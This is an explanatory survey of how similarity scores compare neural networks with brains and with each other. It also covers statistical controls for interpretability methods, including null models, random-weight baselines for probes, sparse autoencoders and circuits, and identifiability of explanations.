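Here X and Y are the two tables of activations with each unit's average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when units in the two systems rise and fall together across images. Networks A and B score 0.94.

RSA and CKA give the same result whether A is compared with B or B with A, but linear prediction does not. B's activation is exactly 1 + a₁/3 + 7a₂/4, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of A's two units, but no linear formula recovers a₁ from B's activation. Almost any two-unit network could fit three images exactly, so the score must come from images not used for the fit.

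### Nine networks and one brain area

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) gave an early sign that similarity scores might not identify the right model. IT is the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. The team scanned 24 people as they looked at 62 images, and used RSA to compare the scans with nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers.

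They also fitted the networks to the brain data by reweighting the main components of each layer's activity, and then the layers themselves. They set the weights using some of the people and images and tested them on others. Fitting raised the share of explainable variation that the trained networks captured from 21 to 48 per cent on average, but it also made the networks harder to tell apart. Before they reweighted the components, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differ from one another, and afterwards none did.

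Storrs and colleagues concluded that what these networks have in common matters more for modelling human vision than their differences. But they would have found the same result if the fitted scores could not detect important differences. Brain data cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows which of the nine networks, if any, has the right mechanism.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

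Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, distinguished between the two possibilities by using a target with a known architecture. They first confirmed the puzzle on Brain-Score's macaque recordings. The linear prediction scores of 15 convolutional networks and transformers had a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.023 in three of the four visual areas. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks with built-in properties of V1 clearly did best.

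They then replaced the recordings with activations from six networks, each serving in turn as the target:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image.
- CORnet-S adds recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network.
- ViT-B/32 is a transformer.
- MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between combining information across patches of the image and across features.

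The candidates were the same six architectures. The correct candidate had the same training data as the target but different random starting weights, except for the Mixer, where the weights were also identical. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and used the 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects that Brain-Score uses for later visual areas. The test was much easier than a test on a brain, because the activations contained no noise and the correct model was always among the candidates.

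With linear prediction, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, so a researcher would have inferred recurrent connections that ResNet18 does not have. In other layers the correct architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. Han and colleagues give no overall success rate. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for the targets they tested, though some wrong architectures scored nearly as high. The gap widened when they used all of a layer's units.

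To see how much the images matter, they computed an index for each target:

index = (score of correct candidate − mean score of wrong ones) / (score of correct candidate + mean score of wrong ones)

If the correct candidate scores 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2. The index was higher for the synthetic objects, for 3,000 ImageNet photographs and for 3,000 pictures from the web than for 135 images of texture and noise. This held even for early layers, although Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for the early visual areas. The index for the web pictures was at least as high as for the ImageNet photographs, so the images need not come from the collection the networks were trained on.

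Neuroscientists rarely expect a candidate model to match the brain in every detail, and are more likely to ask whether the brain uses something like convolution or something like a transformer's attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers and excluded the target's exact architecture from the candidates. The table shows how many of each target's layers gave no significant difference between the two groups.

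| Target | CKA | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, scores within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped in almost every layer. A researcher who tested one network of each kind could easily have picked the wrong kind.

### Adding human variability

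Han and colleagues used noiseless targets, so their results don't show how well identification works with realistic data. Avitan and Golan (2025) studied this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using a large set of human judgements in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures.

1. They fitted 20 vision models to about 4.5 million judgements, using a linear transformation of each model's final layer.
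2. They generated artificial judgements from one fitted model, with as much random variation as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 models to these judgements from scratch.
4. They checked whether the model that had generated the judgements was the best at predicting new ones.

Guessing would pick the right model 5 per cent of the time. The procedure succeeded in fewer than 20 per cent of cases with a few thousand judgements, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80 per cent with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. The procedure often chose a ResNet-50 trained by OpenAI to match images with text when the data came from another model. In a larger set of 30 models, even the choice between convolutional networks and transformers was right only 70.3 per cent of the time.

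Avitan and Golan found that less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but made all the models worse at predicting people's behaviour. Similarly, in Storrs and colleagues' data, fitting improved the match and erased the differences between models. Avitan and Golan tested only behaviour, and they caution that the trade-off could be milder or more severe for neural recordings.

### Better stimuli

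One remedy is to choose images for which the candidate models make different predictions. Han and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether distant parts of an image interact, which could distinguish a densely connected network from one with only local connections. Another remedy is to test predictions on a kind of stimulus not used in the fitting.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tried the latter on a simulated zebrafish larva whose neural circuit is fully known. A language model wrote and revised the code of candidate models in an automated search for the best predictor of the activity of 36 neural units. The candidates were fitted to responses to three patterns of visual motion, and a fourth pattern was held back. The best unconstrained model predicted responses to the first three patterns better than standard forecasting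 methods did, but it failed on the fourth, and its connections did not match the larva's circuit.

When the team used a wiring diagram to limit the search to connections that exist, the resulting model worked on the new pattern and recovered the connections' signs and, roughly, their strengths. Testing on the new pattern had shown that a model was wrong, but the team also needed anatomical information to find the right one.

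The simulation also shows how a correct model can score worse than a wrong one. When Lueckmann and colleagues withheld the sensory input, the true circuit made larger errors than a baseline that predicted average activity. The circuit's activity died away without input, but the recorded activity had continued because the fish was still seeing motion.

### Stricter mappings and both directions

If flexible fitting hides differences, stricter comparisons should reveal them. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and type of training. They measured how clearly each score separated models of the same family from models of different families, using d′ (in standard deviations):

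| Score | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual units) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes (allows only rotations and reflections) | 3.03 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 |

Combining scores can separate groups more clearly. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports a combined d′ of 21.45 for regions of the human visual cortex, nearly five times that of the best single score. In both studies, a score rates higher when it reproduces groups that researchers already recognise. If a convolutional network and a transformer worked alike, a score that detected this would therefore rate lower.

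A comparison can also be too strict. Two animals of the same species do not have matching neurons, so a method that requires a match will rate even their brains as different. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using the strictest mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. In simulated networks, mice and people, soft matching predicted other individuals' responses poorly and was also worse than linear prediction at telling layers or brain areas apart.

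They also argue that the mapping should work in both directions, as it does between two brains. They applied this to *topographic* networks, in which units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex and training encourages neighbours to respond alike. Topographic networks predicted human brain responses about as well as other networks did, but the brain responses predicted the topographic networks much better than the others. In the earlier example, network A predicts B perfectly, and only the reverse test shows that A has a unit B cannot predict.

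Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and good discrimination need not conflict. Their main check was whether a mapping could tell known brain areas apart, which is easier than Avitan and Golan's task of finding the one model that generated the data. They also plan to study a weakness of the reverse mapping, which predicts network units from neurons. Recordings cover only some of the brain's neurons, so a unit may seem to have no counterpart because nobody recorded the relevant cells.

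### Similar activity, different computation

The same problems affect claims that two artificial networks compute alike. Some of the similarity may be an artefact of size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA of two unrelated networks rises roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of images. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which inflates the scores of deeper networks further. (The effect may partly explain Han and colleagues' poor results with texture images, since with only 135 images even a wrong candidate could get a high CKA.)

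Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the images in one network's table, so that its cat may line up with the other's lorry, and recomputing the score many times. If τ is the level that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, then

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

The "Platonic" hypothesis is that vision and language models develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score based only on which items are each other's nearest neighbours. As the models improve, their representations increasingly place the same items close together, but the evidence that their overall representations converge is weak.

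Even after calibration removes chance similarity, networks with high similarity scores can differ in how their units are organised. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits, and 20 more with an extra training term that made hidden units specialise in single digits. Both kinds were about 98.5 per cent accurate. The specialised networks were as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other, with a CKA of 0.976 in both cases and an RSA of 0.961 against 0.958. But a score that compares how units relate to one another, rather than how images do, was 0.958 among the ordinary networks and only 0.502 between the two kinds. Their accuracy on heavily blurred digits also differed slightly, at 28.2 per cent for the specialised networks and 31.8 per cent for the ordinary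 ones.

Interventions test this more directly. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extended the interchange intervention to pairs of networks. The method learns a rotation of each network's activity that lines up the information their behaviour depends on, then moves that information from one network to the other and checks the output. Grant used networks that are shown up to 20 symbols and must respond with the same number. The recurrent networks carry the count forward in their internal state, whereas the transformers recompute it at each step. The internal states of the two kinds were nevertheless fairly similar according to RSA and CKA. Swaps between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, while swaps between two recurrent networks worked.

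RSA also made the opposite error. It gave a low score to the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights, although swaps between those layers succeeded.

But an intervention can be too permissive. In *model stitching*, researchers feed one network's activity through a learned mapping into the later layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that this can succeed even when the networks rely on different visual cues. The mapping may draw on information that the first network carries but does not use. Success in one direction is also weak evidence because, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, any layer trivially maps its own input to its own output. Grant's method requires transfer in both directions and also swaps information within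 each network, which discourages the mapping from using irrelevant activity. Like other interchange interventions, it is hard to apply to brains.

### What a place on Brain-Score supports

A high linear prediction score on Brain-Score is evidence that weighted sums of a network's activations predict the recorded neurons' responses to images like those in the test. This is useful for predicting or controlling neural responses, but even the top score does not show that the brain shares the network's architecture. Han and colleagues mention a study of face-responsive neurons in which a geometric model of faces predicted the responses best, although some of the model's operations have no apparent counterpart in neurons and synapses.

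Small differences in score between the top models are especially uninformative. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmark should be how well one brain predicts another. On the macaque object recordings that Brain-Score uses, models already reach about 90 per cent of that level. Han and colleagues found a similar ceiling, in that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet.

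Low scores can be more informative. Feather and colleagues report that the best models predict activity in the macaque's dorsomedial frontal cortex far less well than other animals' brain activity does. The recordings evidently contain structure that can be predicted from another brain, so the shortfall counts against those models, at least under the mapping used.

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues advise researchers making a claim about mechanism to specify which features of a model they attribute to the brain. A modeller might attribute the order of processing stages, for instance, but not the learning rule. Researchers can then test each claim separately. In one test the paper describes, researchers fed recorded brain activity into a vision network to see where it could support the network's performance. Even activity from early visual areas supported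 performance only when it entered a late layer, which is evidence against matching the network's successive layers to successive areas of the brain.

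## Controls that catch explanations of nothing

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. For each voxel, the team tested whether the signal was higher during the photographs than during rest. Sixteen voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity, so the dead fish appeared to respond to the photographs.

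A voxel passed if its result had a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance. That sounds strict, but the team searched 8,064 voxels:

expected false positives = 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

Sixteen is twice the expected number, but false positives tend to come in clumps because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, especially after the smoothing that is routine in such analyses. The common practice of ignoring very small clusters therefore gives little protection. The team ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels and still found a cluster.

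The remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance threshold by that number. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent across 8,064 voxels, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less conservative methods. One limits the chance of any false positive while allowing for the similarity of neighbouring voxels, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. No voxel passed under either method, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

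The salmon study shows only that uncorrected tests are unreliable, but many people took it as proof that brain imaging does not work. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reports that some bloggers even took it as evidence that the fish was still thinking or had a soul. Most researchers were already correcting their tests. In the full salmon paper, the team counted the fMRI studies that five journals had published in 2008 and found that between 60 and 75 per cent used a correction, although only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists draw their results, blames the misreading of the study partly on the salmon paper's only picture, which shows the active voxels before correction. The result after correction appears only in the text.

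### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for a failure in which a researcher runs a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. That system is usually a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Several methods can produce plausible results even when the network has learned nothing. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that such maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Presumably many maps follow the edges and shapes in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned. Other researchers trained probes on random networks and recovered linguistic properties with surprisingly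 high accuracy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a small demonstration with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers gave a randomly initialised BERT 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for directions in its activity that correlated with whether the review was favourable. Some correlations were significant without correction for multiple tests, and the researchers expect correction to remove them, as it did with the salmon. But a probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance, and the correction does not address that.

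Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, a random network does hold information about its input. It consistently turns "terrible" into one pattern of activity and "wonderful" into another, so a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment. To test that claim, the probe's score should be compared with the score the same procedure gets on a random network, rather than with chance.

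### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with most of the z's equal to zero

Here x is the layer's activity, each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that direction on the current input. Researchers call the z's *latents* and hope that each one stands for a single concept. There may be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often have a language model describe each one and then test whether the description predicts when the latent is active.

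Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
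- a version with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input, and their counterparts at the output;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each word.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from examples of text that activated it. They then gave the model texts with certain words marked, and it classified whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent.

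In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. For some of the models, the team also trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text, which made little difference. The control had fully trained weights but no consistent input, so a high score seems to depend more on each word having a stable pattern than on anything the network learned to do with it.

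The latents themselves were different. In a version with random layers, one latent's strongest examples all involved the single word "tasks". The describing model nevertheless wrote of nouns for responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional setting, which makes the latent sound like an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues measured how far each latent spreads over different words by its entropy:

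H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given word. A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different words and also had accurate descriptions.

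So the autoencoders probably did find something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the standard score did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this. They also mention two earlier studies, one on single-layer transformers and one on chess-playing models, in which autoencoders did clearly better on trained networks than on random ones. They suspect that language is a special case because most words are rare, and a random network may pass on this sparse structure for the autoencoder to find.

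A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another fixed the weights that determine when each latent is active. A third let the directions move during training but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above. For the accuracy of descriptions, these baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. For recognising a concept with a probe on a few latents, they scored 0.69 against 0.72, and for editing facts in the model by changing latents, 0.73 against 0.72.

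The third version is a weaker control than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting one. In the main model's 2,304-dimensional space, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to one another, so each dictionary entry could still learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of the activity's variance that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Editing and reconstruction scores therefore do differ between trained and random dictionaries, though by less than one might hope.

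The probing score is harder to defend, because it reached 0.70 with completely random directions, the same as with a fully trained autoencoder at that setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study.

### A test against null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test. The comparison systems are *null models*, which resemble the network under study but lack the mechanism in question. The test has four steps:

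1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Apply the method to the real network and record the score.
3. Build B null models, apply the whole method to each one from scratch, and record those scores.
4. Compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the real network is 81 per cent accurate, and probes on 7 of 100 random networks do as well or better. Then p is 8/101, or about 0.079, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If only 4 of the 100 did, p would be 5/101, just under the threshold.

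The added ones count the real network as a member of the group. If it were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any B, but p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100.

That limit matters when a researcher tests many layers. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each one to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 null models, no layer could pass, however good its score. The researcher would need at least 239 null models.

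The third step is easy to get wrong. A method that searches for the best layer, units or circuit has to search each null model just as thoroughly. Otherwise, it compares the best of many candidates with one picked at random. The random units in the localizer studies of AlKhamissi and colleagues are a weaker control in this respect, because they were chosen without a search.

### Three probing experiments

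*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three familiar kinds of probing result, using 100 random networks each time. For the first, sentiment in BERT, the researchers averaged each layer's activity over the words of a review and trained a linear probe on 1,000 examples. Probes on every layer of the pretrained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks, though the gap widened towards the later layers. Averaging over words probably helped the random networks, since the words in a review reveal much of its sentiment.

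The second experiment used a probe to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the random networks. Even so, their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

In the third, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. An earlier study had presented this kind of result as a sign that language models contain a model of the world. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. From the embeddings alone, the probe accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45). After all the random layers, it accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained layers did somewhat better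 than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

The 25 standard deviations are measured against the spread among the random networks, which is so small that even a slight improvement in R² can produce such a number. It is also unclear how much of the improvement the trained layers created, because random layers lose some of the geographic information in the embeddings, and a trained layer would beat them just by preserving it. Showing that the model builds a better map across its layers requires comparing them with the embeddings' own score of 0.45.

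A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The embedding of "the" already identifies it as a determiner, and most of this information remains after passing through random layers. A trained layer can therefore encode the part of speech of nearly every word and still do no better than a random one. The test measures what training added, but BERT might rely heavily on information that was available without training. A failure can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a real difference.

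Passing suggests that training made the property easier to read from the activity, but not that the network uses it.

### Which null?

Random weights are only one choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, and they support different conclusions:

| Null model | What a higher score on the real network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training matters, beyond the network's layout and its inputs |
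| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers preserve or add to what the embeddings hold |
| One block of layers reset | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on particular units |
| Labels shuffled | The activity is really related to the labels |
| Early checkpoint from training | The property grew later in training |

Some of these controls are useless for some methods. A rotation mixes the units but keeps all distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe trained after the rotation does as well as one trained before it, and RSA and CKA give the same scores. A rotation is therefore a sensible control for the claim that one unit represents Paris, but not for the claim that the layer does.

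Shuffled labels have a different weakness, in that they don't catch the error that random networks expose. If a researcher randomly reassigns "favourable" and "unfavourable" among the film reviews, a probe has nothing to learn and should perform at chance on new reviews. A probe on a random network with the true labels would easily beat chance, so it would pass this control.

Two papers from September 2026 reached opposite conclusions about shuffling. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve differential equations and looks in their activity for physical concepts that vary over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time turns a smooth pattern into a jagged one. Since even an untrained network computes smooth functions, every concept in the study easily beat its shuffled version. The researchers instead compared each network with 5 untrained ones and at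 least 15 trained on other equations, and required a score above the 95th percentile of that group. Because the group includes networks trained on other equations, this tests whether a concept is specific to the problem, and a concept useful for many equations might fail.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines claims about how models explain their own answers. The researchers estimated directions in a model's activity that supposedly carry a cue towards one answer option, then checked whether intervening along them changed the result. They used two controls. The first was a random direction with the same statistics as typical activity, which shows whether any typical disturbance would have the same effect. The second was a direction obtained by shuffling the options in the training data and repeating the estimation. This control is stricter because the refitted direction also has whatever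 advantages the fitting procedure confers, and it was the one that separated real effects from spurious ones.

The two results are compatible. A useful control keeps everything that could produce the score except what the researcher claims is producing it. Shuffling the physics data removed too much, because it removed the smoothness along with the concept.

The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave these controls out. None of the null models requires training another language model, and rotating data or shuffling labels takes hardly any computation. The exception is a method that itself takes a lot of computation, such as training a large autoencoder, because the researcher would have to repeat it for every null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That is reasonable as long as the paper does not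 present the hypothesis as a finding.

### Testing circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues had already applied formal tests to circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They first set out three strict requirements: the circuit should perform as well as the full model, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

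For the first requirement, they compared the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt, and tested whether

|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1

A circuit fails the test if it outscores the model on 70 per cent of prompts or on only 30 per cent, because the aim is to reproduce the model, not to improve on it. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass even if it scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half.

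For the second, they removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining model's scores were statistically independent of the full model's. For the third, they removed each connection in turn and compared the effect with that of removing a randomly added connection, which they assumed to be useless. They applied a Bonferroni correction here because a circuit may have many connections.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small transformers whose weights had been compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One continues a repeated sequence, one completes the documentation for a function in code, one is the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary and John", and one picks a year later than a given year.

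| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing relevant outside it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary and John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct explanation can pass. But the first two tests reverse the logic of the p-value for probes by assuming that the circuit is ideal and looking for evidence against it. A circuit can therefore also pass because there was too little data to reveal its flaws, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The failures are safer to interpret. For example, they could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth in the "Mary and John" circuit, without making either less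 faithful.

They also ran two less strict tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. These showed that the published circuits, whatever their faults, are far from arbitrary. The "Mary and John" and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent.

The second lenient test gave less clear results. Removing a published circuit always did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, "Mary and John" and later-year, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers replaced the missing values with those from an altered prompt, though not when they used zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

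Random circuits are fairly easy to beat, because the published circuit was found by a search. The later proposal is to run the same search on networks with random weights and measure how faithful the resulting circuits are. Even if a circuit beat all of those, other circuits in the trained network might fit equally well, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem.

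## When several explanations fit equally well

Suppose a circuit for naming capitals passes the null-model test, but another circuit in the same trained network, made of different attention heads, passes just as easily. The two circuits would be rival explanations of how the model gets from "France" to "Paris". The test compares each circuit only with random networks, so we can't use it to choose between them.

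### Too little evidence or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of such ties. In *underspecification*, the evidence is too limited to separate the candidates. For example, a researcher might train a probe for "Europe" on prompts about France, Spain, Japan and Peru. A probe that instead detected countries that use the euro would classify all four correctly, and would fail only on a prompt about a country like Norway, which is in Europe but doesn't use the euro. The problem mainly affects probes, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps. The paper's main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be, though more varied prompts would also help in this example.

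In *overdetermination*, the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small come close to this, since they can take over most of the name movers' function. Overdetermination mainly affects circuits and other explanations based on interventions. The rival explanations each describe a real pathway, and testing more ordinary prompts will not distinguish them if the pathways give the same output on every prompt. The researcher needs a different kind of test, usually an intervention on individual parts.

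### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available kind of data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. To apply this idea to explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- **μ** is a distribution of questions about the network. It determines which questions count and how much weight each one gets. A question can concern normal behaviour ("what is the output for this input?") or an intervention ("what would the output be if this unit were set to 1?").
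- **ℰ** is the class of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- **D** is an error measure, the distance between an explanation's answer and the correct one.

Let N(q) be the network's actual answer to a question q, and S(e, q) the answer that follows from explanation e. The *risk* of e is its expected error:

L(e) = average of D(N(q), S(e, q)) over questions q drawn from μ

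The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest risk. Researchers can agree beforehand to ignore some differences between explanations, such as a rotation of the coordinates.

Identifiability therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network. Collecting more data on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of each explanation's risk, but it cannot break an exact tie. Even when a single explanation has the lowest risk, it may be a poor one. If a network stores information about capitals across hundreds of units and ℰ contains only single units, one unit may have the lowest risk in ℰ even though that risk is high. Researchers need to check how low the lowest risk is, as well as how many explanations share it.

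### A network with two copies of its input

The paper works through a network with one input, X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal units copy the input, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

The allowed explanations are the four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. A circuit's prediction is the network's output with every unit outside the circuit fixed at 0. If a question involves setting a unit, the prediction takes account of that setting only if the unit is in the circuit. The error is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, averaged over X.

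Suppose first that μ contains only questions about normal outputs. The circuit {A} fixes B at 0, so its output is A OR 0, which equals X, and it makes no errors. The same is true of {B}. The circuit {A, B} leaves everything in place, so it makes no errors either. All three have a risk of 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its risk is p.

A preference for the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping the names of A and B does not change the network, so no rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them. Shapley values give A and B equal credit here, but they would do the same if the output were A AND B, where the network needs both units.

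Now suppose that μ also includes questions about setting A or B directly. In the table, "X" means that the output equals the input.

| Question | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |

If A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} ignores A and predicts X, so it is wrong when X is 0. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when B is set to 1. If p is 1/2 and the five questions are equally likely, {A} and {B} each have a risk of 0.2 and the empty circuit has a risk of 0.7. Only {A, B} still has a risk of 0, so the task is now identifiable.

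As long as some allowed explanation answers every question about the network correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so. Researchers therefore cannot make an explanation unique by dropping questions, because that can only enlarge the set.

The example is easier than real cases because the researcher knows which interventions will separate the pathways. In a large model, a redundant pathway may work only in some contexts, and finding interventions that expose it is an open problem. The unique answer is correct, but it doesn't simplify the network because it includes every internal unit.

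### Causal abstraction

A circuit specifies which parts of a network matter, while a claim about an algorithm also specifies what those parts compute. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network rather than a "just-so" story about it. The paper describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing each variable from others.

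An *alignment* assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of units and gives a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. It can leave some units unassigned. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

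Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm is:

Y₁ = (shape 1 is the same as shape 2)

Y₂ = (shape 3 is the same as shape 4)

output = (Y₁ is the same as Y₂)

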